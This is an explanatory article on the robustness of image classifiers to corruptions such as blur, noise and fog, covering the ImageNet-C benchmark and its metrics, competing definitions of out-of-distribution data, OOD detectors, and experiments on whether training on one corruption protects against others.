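# Does training on corrupted images make vision models robust, and are such images out of distribution?

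## What are image corruptions, and how is robustness to them measured?

An image corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, noise or fog, that no attacker chose and that leaves the correct label unchanged. Most people can still recognize a bicycle in fog, but computer vision models, the programs that classify images or find objects in them, are less reliable on corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that mistakes a bicycle for a motorbike because of noise, blur or low light, and notes that models built for other visual tasks have the same weakness. This matters in practice because cameras on cars are exposed to sandstorms and cameras in factories gather dirt.

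Adding corrupted images to the training set is an obvious way to make a model more robust to them. Researchers usually leave out the corruptions they test on, because they want to measure how the model performs under conditions absent from its training data. They call corrupted images out of distribution, a loose term for any test data that differ from the training data.

### Corruptions, attacks and new subjects

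Much of the research on robustness concerns attackers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, tailored to make a particular classifier give a wrong answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it using an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a classifier $f$, and a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes. A change $\delta$ from $\Delta$ succeeds if $f$ gives $x+\delta$ any label other than $y$. The set normally holds only changes too small to notice. For example, one RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, lets each pixel value move by at most 8/255 of its range. A classifier counts as correct on an image only if no change in $\Delta$ succeeds. Computing this worst-case accuracy exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run strong attacks to get an upper bound on it.

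Nobody searches for the fog that will hurt a given classifier most, and fog is plain to see. Here the natural measure is an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\right]$$

where $C$ is a set of corruptions, $c$ is one of them, and $D$ is the distribution that labelled images come from. In words: draw an image, corrupt it, check whether the classifier still gives the right label, and average the results over images and then over corruptions. The definition lets some corruptions count for more than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich mean the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world.

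Images of a new subject pose a different problem from corrupted images. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that is then shown a fox. None of its possible answers is right, so the best it can do is flag the image as unfamiliar. Researchers call this a semantic shift. A blurred dog is a case of covariate shift, and the classifier should still label it "dog".

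Covariate shift has an exact definition. Suppose that the training images $X$ and their labels $Y$ come from a joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$, and the test data from $P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$. If the two are equal, nothing has shifted, and a model that does well on enough training data should do about as well on the test data. Under covariate shift the images change while the relation between image and label does not:

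$$P_{\text{train}}(X)\neq P_{\text{test}}(X),\qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y\mid X)=P_{\text{test}}(Y\mid X).$$

Corrupted photographs are a common example of distribution shift. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) use them to isolate covariate shift, and use photographs of unfamiliar classes to isolate semantic shift. But in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) regard corrupted images as rare draws from an unchanged distribution.

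The second half of the definition also becomes doubtful when a corruption is strong. A test image keeps the label of the clean photograph even if the added fog is so thick that no one could identify the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out the strongest level of the standard corruptions because the damage at that level often hides the object.

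### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Those standard corruptions come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 validation images for testing the trained model. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of corruption, in four groups, and applied each to the validation images at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (drastic). This produced 75 corrupted versions of each validation image, or 3.75 million test images.

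Most corruption types imitate something that happens to real cameras and files. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and shot noise arises because light comes in discrete packets. Bit errors can cause impulse noise, which scatters coloured pixels across the image. Motion blur occurs when a camera moves quickly, and zoom blur when it moves quickly towards its subject. Frost imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. Some types vary from image to image even at a fixed severity. For example, each photograph gets a different fog pattern.

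The programs apply only one type of corruption to each image, so they never combine fog and motion blur, for example. The one small exception is that Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the finished images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage.

Some corruption types are much harder than others. The table gives the error rate of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on each type, averaged over the five severities. Its error rate on clean images is 43.5%.

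| Group | Corruption types, with AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic distortion 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG compression 60.7% |

A plain average of error rates would let the hard types dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's errors. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

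$$\text{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. By convention both appear as percentages, AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

An accurate classifier will tend to have a low mCE simply because it is accurate. To see how much a corruption takes away from a classifier, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error on clean images first:

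$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) adds them, and the formula gives the published scores only when the brackets are included.

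ResNet-50, a widely used network a few years newer than AlexNet, has a corruption error of 80 on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's average error on this noise is 88.6%, so ResNet-50 gets about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% of the noisy images wrong. On clean images, ResNet-50's error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. The noise therefore raises ResNet-50's error by 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 percentage points and AlexNet's by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1. The relative corruption error is 47.0 / 45.1 = 1.04, or 104. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but the noise raises its error rate slightly more.

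The same holds across the benchmark. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Larger networks of a newer design did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. It is useful to look at both scores because the relative score can mislead on its own. A classifier that guesses at random is about as inaccurate on clean images as on corrupted ones, so its relative error would be about zero.

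An mCE measures errors relative to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's 76.7 means it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that ResNet-50's accuracy over all the corrupted images is 39.2%. The benchmark gives the 15 corruption types equal weight, although the definition of corruption robustness calls for weighting them by real-world frequency. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that severity 3 on one type can mean far more distortion than severity 3 on another.

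Scores have fallen considerably since 2019. Yang and colleagues list ConvNeXt-base, a network trained with modern methods, at 53.6. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for a simple classifier on top of a seven-billion-parameter model trained on unlabeled images. Researchers also use the metric beyond classifiers. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies it to models that take both images and text as input, across 49 types of corruption.

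The test also requires the classifier to judge each image alone, without adapting to the other images it receives. Schneider and colleagues thought this too strict for many uses, since a car in a sandstorm receives a long stream of sandy pictures. Many networks include a step called batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals by their average and spread. A network normally keeps the averages and spreads from its training images, but these no longer fit when the images are corrupted. Schneider and colleagues recomputed them from the corrupted test images, without any labels, and ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Blending the old statistics with those from just one corrupted image lowered it to 71.4. This suggests that a fair part of the added error came from outdated statistics rather than an inability to recognise the objects.

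### Why the test corruptions stay out of training

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training images to the training set. The copies keep their original labels, so the model learns to ignore the alterations. Cropped and mirrored copies have long been routine. Yang and colleagues describe augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness, and its gains can be large. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several simple alterations of the same picture, has an mCE of 65.3 in the comparison by Schneider and colleagues.

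If training on blended alterations helps, training on ImageNet-C's own corruptions, such as fog and noise, should help more, but the benchmark's rules advise against it. An earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only calls the practice "discouraged" and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Researchers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise. They can also tune a method before the final test on four extra types of corruption: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

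Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how well a model handles corruptions that are new to it, as people can with a new Instagram filter. No benchmark can include every corruption a camera will meet, so the 15 types have to stand in for the rest, which they can do only if the model has not been specially prepared for them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that a model whose makers know the test corruptions can "trivially adapt" to them. A good score would then show adaptation to those 15 types, but would be little evidence that the model could handle others. Mintun and colleagues add that excluding the exact test corruptions from training may not be enough if the augmentations resemble them.

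Wang and colleagues go further in their survey and make the rule part of the definition of corruption robustness, which they apply only to classifiers whose training data contained none of the test corruptions. This definition suits a study of generalisation, but it is less suited to an engineer who knows that a camera will be used in fog and wants it to work there by whatever means. Training on foggy images is a way to prepare for those conditions, so a test that forbids it doesn't measure what the engineer needs to know.

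The rule is also based on the assumption that training on a corruption would work so easily that the result would be uninformative. Some of the early studies that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite give reason to doubt this. In one of them, training on several kinds of blur slightly lowered performance.

Whether these corruptions are new to a model depends on its training data. ImageNet's training photographs are mostly clean, so in 2019 it was reasonable to treat blur and noise as new to a model trained only on ImageNet. Many current models train on huge collections of web images, and in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that these collections include images with much the same noise, blur, weather and compression damage as in ImageNet-C.

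## Are corrupted images really out of distribution?

Whether a foggy photograph is out of distribution depends on whether "distribution" means the training set or all the pictures the camera takes. The photograph may be unlike anything in a training set of a few thousand pictures, even if the same camera takes similar ones every November.

Researchers usually decide whether an image is out of distribution by comparing it with the training data. Wang and colleagues, for example, class corruption robustness as a form of domain generalisation, in which a model is trained on one kind of data and then applied to unknown kinds. Drenkow and colleagues instead use the process that produces the images as their reference, and that process occasionally yields a foggy or blurred picture.

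### Loose and strict definitions

In the loose sense, test data are out of distribution (OOD) if they differ in any way from the training data. This definition compares whole collections of images, so it cannot be used to decide whether a single photograph is OOD. For example, if 1% of the training photographs and 10% of the test photographs show fog, the test data are OOD even though every condition in them also appears in the training data.

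Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this "difference-in-distribution" definition. They distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Benchmark corruptions fit the name "transformed", since a program makes each one by altering an ordinary photograph. Farquhar and Gal worry that people will mistake progress on one type for progress on OOD data in general. For instance, a network that performs well on blurred images may still fail on a new class of object.

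The strict sense uses the support of a distribution, which is roughly the set of outcomes that the distribution can produce. Data are OOD if they lie outside it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for programs that detect unfamiliar images, found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one. It concerns pairs of an image and its label. A distribution $P_{\text{OOD}}$ is out of distribution relative to $P_{\text{ID}}$ if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $A$ with

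$$P_{\text{OOD}}(A)>\delta\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{ID}}(A)<\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } \varepsilon>0.$$

A probability smaller than every positive number is zero, so $P_{\text{ID}}$ must never produce nearly all of what $P_{\text{OOD}}$ produces. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car in a dataset of animals, where a car picture labeled "car" has probability zero under $P_{\text{ID}}$. A blurred dog labeled "dog" is a harder case, because it is out of distribution only if $P_{\text{ID}}$ includes no blurred dogs.

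### A causal model of where images come from

To answer such questions, Drenkow and colleagues describe the data-generating process with a structural causal model. This is a graph of variables in which each variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a random term. Their model has the following variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Corruptions that arise there |
|---|---|---|
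| Task $T$ | The question about the image, such as "which street sign is this?" | |
| Concept $C$ | The things the task asks about | |
| Environment $E$ | Appearance $E_A$, such as weather and lighting, and distracting objects $E_D$ | Rain, snow, fog, glare, occlusion |
| Sensor $S$ | The camera, with its position, lens and noise | Noise, motion blur, defocus, lens distortion |
| Rendering $R$ | Processing after capture | JPEG compression, quantisation, filters |
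| Image $X$ | The finished picture | |
| Label $Y$ | The right answer, given the picture and the task | |

With a separate random term $\varepsilon$ for each variable, the equations are

$$E_A=\alpha(T,\varepsilon_A),\quad E_D=\beta(T,E_A,\varepsilon_D),\quad C=\gamma(T,E_A,\varepsilon_C),$$
$$S=\psi(C,E_D,\varepsilon_S),\quad R=\rho(S,\varepsilon_R),\quad X=\lambda(R,\varepsilon_X),\quad Y=\kappa(T,X,\varepsilon_Y).$$

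Working through the equations in order generates an image. The task and chance determine the weather, the weather influences which objects are present, the camera records the scene, and software processes the recording. Together, the equations imply a probability for every combination of values, including those with snow.

An intervention replaces one of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. Setting the concept to a constant $c$, written $do(c)$, puts the same object in every scene. This differs from selecting photographs that already show the object. Suppose signs warning of ice stand mostly in cold places. Selecting photographs of these signs also selects for cold weather, whereas adding a sign to every scene leaves the weather unchanged.

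A soft intervention replaces the equation with a chosen distribution instead of a constant. For example, a tester could draw the weather $E_A$ from a distribution $p^*(E_A)$ in which half of all days are snowy. Drenkow and colleagues propose this as the natural way to test robustness, because average accuracy barely reflects performance in rare conditions. A classifier might read 95% of street signs correctly in ordinary weather and 40% in snow. If snow appears in 0.5% of images, the classifier's overall accuracy is 0.995 × 95% + 0.005 × 40% = 94.7%, only about 0.3 percentage points below its accuracy in ordinary weather. If snow appears in half of the test images, overall accuracy falls to 67.5%.

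Drenkow and colleagues use the example of street signs to distinguish corruption from distribution shift. Suppose a car maker assumes all its images will come from one place. If the cars then go to another country, the landscape, languages and signs change, which is a true distribution shift. Snow in the original place is a low-probability sample from the original distribution. Generating extra snow for a test changes how often snow appears in the test, but not how often it falls. Some conditions can stay rare even when the location changes. For example, snow is rare in both Egypt and Florida.

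### Rare conditions and small samples

Drenkow and Unberath (2023) turned this idea into four categories in *RobustCLEVR*, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes. They treat the causal model as a statement of what researchers believe about the world before sampling from it. The examples in the table continue the street-sign case.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A change in the distribution of any variable, or in how it depends on its causes | The cars go to another country |
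| Out of distribution | Concepts or conditions outside the support of the causal model | Snow, if the model gives it zero probability |
| Long tail | Images that the process produces, but rarely | Snow, if the model gives it a probability of 0.5% |
| Adversarial | A direct intervention on the finished image, $do(X=X')$ | An attacker alters the picture file |

OOD in this strict sense is an extreme case of distribution shift. Snow appears twice in the table because its category depends on the causal model, not the photograph.

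It doesn't depend on the training set either. Suppose that snow appears in 0.5% of a camera's images and that an engineer draws 200 of them at random for training. The probability that none shows snow is

$$0.995^{200}\approx 0.37.$$

So more than a third of such training sets would contain no snow, even though snow is in distribution. The engineer would need 598 images for a 95% chance of at least one with snow, and a network is unlikely to learn much about snow from one image.

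Real collections are often more likely than this to miss a rare condition, because pictures from one day share the same weather. If the 200 images came from 20 randomly chosen days, ten from each, and it snowed on 0.5% of days, the chance that none show snow would be $0.995^{20}$, or about 90%. If a training set lacks a corruption, that is therefore weak evidence that the process cannot produce it.

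### Problems with the causal view

The data-generating process in this account is an assumption. Drenkow and colleagues accept that the true distribution is usually unknown, and suggest checking the assumed one against records such as the time, place and camera settings. Drenkow and Unberath do not claim that their own causal models match how real corruptions arise.

This leaves a lot to judgement. One engineer may define the process as "what this camera records in July", which makes snow impossible, and another as "what this camera records in ten years", which makes it only rare. ImageNet-C has the same problem. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that researchers connected their test corruptions to the tails of a real distribution only loosely, if at all. Without such a connection, calling those corruptions "long tail" is as much an assumption as calling them OOD.

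A model also learns only from its sample. A network trained on 200 pictures without snow has the same weights, and makes the same mistakes on a snowy street, whether the true probability of snow is 0.5% or zero. To predict those mistakes, one has to know what was in the training set. The assumed process does matter when deciding what to do next. If snow is rare but possible, more pictures from the same camera will eventually include it. If the process cannot produce snow, the engineer has to find or make snowy pictures another way.

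For many current models, even the training sample is hard to determine. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines OOD separately for each stage of training, because each stage has its own data and outsiders can often see only part of it. For example, a network might train first on web pictures, including some foggy ones, and then on a smaller set of clear ones. Foggy pictures would then be OOD for the second stage but not the first.

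In 2021, Drenkow and colleagues took the causal view but still recommended keeping corruptions out of training and validation and using them only in the final evaluation, which is much the same rule as ImageNet-C's. They counted 18 studies that trained on corruptions, and in ten of them the training corruptions appeared to match the test corruptions. They thought this was probably an unfair test of rare events, because the real world has too many rare conditions for anyone to list in advance. By 2023, Drenkow and Unberath had moved away from this recommendation. They considered it more likely that the true distribution contains some corrupted images and that a model may train on a few of them, and they tested what happens when it does.

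No image is out of distribution under the strict definition if we model the camera as adding Gaussian noise to every pixel, which is a common assumption. Gaussian noise can produce errors of any size, so every possible image, including heavy fog, a page of text and pure static, has a probability above zero and lies within the support.

The probabilities are extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. An error of 40 is then 20 standard deviations, and its density is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, of the density at zero error. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. If fog changed all of them by 40, the factors would multiply to about $10^{-13{,}000{,}000}$, which is not zero, although no camera will ever produce fog by accident in this way.

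The definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* partly avoids this problem because it includes the label. Noise could turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a car, but a dataset of animals never contains the label "car". So the definition still excludes new classes, but it counts all corrupted images of known classes as in distribution.

Density is a poor guide in high dimensions, so replacing "zero probability" with "very low probability density" does not solve the problem. Suppose a camera photographs an evenly lit grey wall, with independent Gaussian noise on each of the 150,528 values. The single most probable picture is perfectly grey, yet the camera never takes it, because there is always some noise. Blurring one of the real photographs by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours removes most of the noise and brings the picture closer to perfect grey. This raises its density by a factor of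 about $10^{29{,}000}$, even though the camera would never produce anything so smooth.

This is why it matters that Drenkow and colleagues apply their threshold to the causes of an image, calling a weather condition $e$ rare if $p(E_A=e)<\delta$ for some small $\delta$. We can estimate how often it snows, and we can divide a continuous quantity such as blur into ranges. Rarity is less informative for combinations of causes. If 20 independent factors each take ten equally common values, every combination has a probability of $10^{-20}$ and would count as rare. The term "long tail" is therefore useful only if we say which condition is rare.

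### Should an OOD detector flag a blurred dog?

An OOD detector scores each image and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The system may then withhold the classifier's answer or ask a person to look at the image. Researchers disagree about whether the detector should flag a blurred photograph of a dog when "dog" is one of the classifier's classes.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes three positions. Some researchers count every image with a changed appearance as out of distribution. Others count such images as in distribution if they show a known class. In failure detection, an image counts as in distribution only if the classifier gets it right. If a classifier recognises 70 of 100 blurred images of dogs, an ideal detector would flag all 100 under the first position, none under the second, and the 30 mistakes under the third.

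Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue against flagging corrupted images. They say that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, and that a detector works against this aim if it rejects every unusual-looking picture. In full-spectrum detection, the detector has to flag new classes but accept known classes in unfamiliar forms. Zhang and colleagues agree, and add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry picture of a dog unknown.

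Existing detectors do badly on this task. Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested whether detectors could pick out letters. One simple detector flags images on which the classifier has little confidence in its top answer. Its AUROC was 88.8%, meaning it ranked a random letter as stranger than a random digit 88.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. When the test also included digits from other sources, such as photographs of house numbers, as known classes, the AUROC fell to 32.5%, so the detector usually ranked digits as stranger than letters.

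They also built a detector using only the averages and spreads of signals in the network's first layer, which capture a picture's style but very little about its subject. This detector scored 99.8% on the original test, which did not include the unfamiliar digits. Because style alone is enough to score well on such a test, a good score is weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

Yang, Zhou and Liu's own method estimates how unusual an image's features are overall and subtracts how unusual its style is. It scored 96.7% on the letters with the unfamiliar digits included. The gain was smaller when they trained on CIFAR-10 and counted its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, as in distribution. On similar new classes, the method then scored 75.7%, against 71.6% for the confidence-based detector. The method assumes that subject and style are independent, which is doubtful in a model like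 the one Drenkow and colleagues propose, where the weather influences which objects appear, as when snow makes snowploughs more likely.

In a larger test with ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added three sets of images to the known classes: 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-C, a set of drawings and other renditions, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. When the new classes were similar to the known ones, most detectors lost more than ten percentage points of AUROC. The confidence-based detector fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and MOS, which lost the least, fell from 72.9% to 66.2%. These figures combine the three sets, so they do not show how much of the loss came from corruptions. *ImageNet-OOD* examined ImageNet-C separately and found that all the detectors it tested reacted to the corruptions.

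Data augmentation helped here too. Training the classifier with AugMix raised the full-spectrum AUROC of a detector called SHE from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the comparison.

But some of the flags may have been useful. In the same test, the standard classifier's accuracy on known classes fell from 76.2% to 54.4% once the altered images were included. A detector that accepted all of the known-class images would have let through the classifier's mistakes on nearly half of them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a safety monitor should catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is OOD. Its experiments show that very good OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and that OOD tests fail to identify the monitor that catches errors best.

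*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) applies defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness to images at the highest severity. It measures how well a detector finds all of the corrupted images and, separately, how well it finds the ones that the classifier gets wrong. The error-based score is more useful for a car that should act on its classifier's output only when the output is reliable. However, it doesn't test whether an image is out of distribution, because one network can correctly classify a blurred dog that another network gets wrong.

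A detector that flags every corruption can also be useful. For example, a hospital that wants to know when a scanner is faulty needs a warning even if the classifier still gives the right answers. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) develops a detector that looks for changes in fine image detail, regardless of what the images are used for, and tests it on corrupted ImageNet pictures.

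The strength of the blur also matters. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades distorted images by how much they impair human performance, because the numerical settings of a distortion program are arbitrary. It sorts the distortions into a reference group and near, far and extreme OOD, and people do no better than chance on the extreme group. Those who want a detector to accept blurred dogs argue that people can still recognise the dog, so even by their standards the detector should flag a picture too blurred for anyone to name the animal.

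## Does training a classifier on some corruptions protect it against others?

Training a classifier on foggy pictures might help it recognise objects in fog, and might also help it recognise them in snow. The ImageNet-C rule against training on the test corruptions is based on the assumption that the improvement in fog comes easily. The improvement in snow matters too, because an engineer cannot list every condition a camera will meet.

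In experiments since 2018, training on a corruption has usually made classifiers much better at handling that corruption. The effect on other corruptions has ranged from a large gain to a large loss.

### Gains on the trained corruption

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) first compared three ImageNet classifiers with people. They grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car and chair, because few people can name a dog's exact breed. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of the 16 classes. Most experiments had only five or six participants, but together they judged almost 83,000 pictures.

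People did better than the classifiers on most of the 12 distortions. Their lead was large for blur, rotation and uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount within a fixed range. The classifiers also tended to favour a few classes when the distortion was strong. For example, ResNet-152 labelled nearly every picture with strong uniform noise as a bottle.

To test whether training could close this gap, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories, using about a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures. Each network saw one type of distortion, at strengths drawn from the levels used in the test, and beat the human participants by a wide margin on that type. Two more networks, each trained on eight types of distortion, reached high accuracy on all eight.

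The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the specialist networks were trained on huge numbers of pictures with exactly these distortions and the participants had no comparable training. Still, it shows that ResNet-50 can learn to recognise objects in heavily distorted pictures.

Li and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with a far larger and more modern network. Their ViT-Huge model was first trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned web images, and then on ImageNet. They trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions of LAION-C, their benchmark of artificial corruptions that are rare even on the web. The table gives its accuracy on 16 classes before and after this extra training.

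| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
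| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over the picture | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy on the six distortions rose from 57.2% to 87.7%, so the extra training removed about 70% of the errors. The error rate on clean pictures rose slightly, from 0.2% to 0.8%. Even when trained directly on pictures with stickers, the model got about a third of such pictures wrong.

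Li and colleagues ran this test to check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the objects. They do not recommend the training as a way to make models robust, and they suspect that the model learned cues people would not use. They trained and tested on the same six distortions, so the scores after training don't show whether it would help with a seventh. One could find out by leaving one distortion out of training and then testing on it.

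### Little protection against a missing corruption

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on one distortion each, tested them on the others, and compared them with a network trained on clean colour pictures. Training on one distortion slightly improved performance on a few others and worsened it on some.

The clearest failure involved uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on one of them had close to chance accuracy on the other, even though both make a picture look grainy to most people.

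To test whether more varied training images help, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on an equal mix of uniform noise and one other distortion. These networks did better than networks trained on a single distortion, both on the distortions in their training and on a few others. However, they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), while the single-distortion networks trained for only 100. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the longer training may explain most of the improvement, since a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when it trained for 200 epochs instead of 100.

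Their strongest test used the two networks trained for 200 epochs on eight types of distortion. One network's set included salt-and-pepper noise but not uniform noise, and the other's was the reverse. On the missing type of noise, they got 11 to 14% of pictures right, compared with 6.25% for guessing and more than 70% for a specialist. So training on eight other distortions, including a similar-looking noise, closed at most about an eighth of the gap between guessing and a specialist.

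Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) saw a similar pattern in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a larger study of real photographs. They used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the corruptions from ImageNet-C, which suggests that the earlier results weren't peculiar to the 16 classes or the distortions that Geirhos and colleagues chose. They trained some ResNet-50s on a single corruption, such as fog, contrast or Gaussian noise, and another on a combination of Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression. They chose a severity at random for each training picture.

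Taori and colleagues then tested these networks on a grid of corruptions. For the most part, the networks were robust only to the corruptions they had trained on, though some also improved on others.

### Gaussian noise helped with other corruptions

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) had more success in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training it with Gaussian noise. They added the noise to only half of the images in each batch so that the network would stay accurate on clean ones.

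The strength of the noise mattered. Rusak and colleagues tried nine values for its standard deviation, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and found that about 0.5 worked best. This is stronger than the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, whose standard deviation is 0.38 at the highest severity.

The extra training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. ImageNet-C includes three types of noise, so part of the gain came from training on what was essentially a test corruption. On the other 12 types, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The next table shows each of these separately.

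| Corruption | Standard ResNet-50 | After noise training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass blur | 27% | 38% | +11 |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | +9 |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | +8 |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% | +6 |
| Frost | 38% | 44% | +6 |
| Elastic distortion | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | +4 |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | +2 |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 0 |
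| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | −2 |

Training on noise can protect a classifier against corruptions that are not noise. Training on one type of noise also improved accuracy on another: accuracy on impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57%.

This seems to contradict the results from 2018. Rusak and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. But Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network and kept half of the pictures clean, while the 2018 networks were trained from scratch, some of them on distorted pictures only. Training from scratch worked less well when Rusak and colleagues tried it. It is hard to tell from these experiments how much each difference mattered.

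Training on noise that matched the benchmark more closely gave less protection against other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues compared noise whose strength was drawn from ImageNet-C's own five levels with noise at the single best strength. Using the five levels gave higher accuracy on Gaussian noise (67% versus 58%) but lower accuracy on the 12 other types of corruption (45.2% versus 47.1%). The overall scores don't show this difference because they were almost equal, at 49.2% and 49.4%.

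They also developed a more elaborate method, Adversarial Noise Training (ANT). A small network learns to generate the noise that causes the classifier to make the most mistakes, while the classifier learns to recognise pictures despite that noise. One version can produce small patterns covering several neighbouring pixels, somewhat like snowflakes, and it raised accuracy on snow to 39%. But its accuracy on the 12 types of corruption other than noise was 47.0%, no better than training with simple Gaussian noise.

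### Why noise training can make fog harder

In the table above, noise training lowered accuracy only on fog, and the loss was small. Earlier studies had found much larger losses, and Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019).

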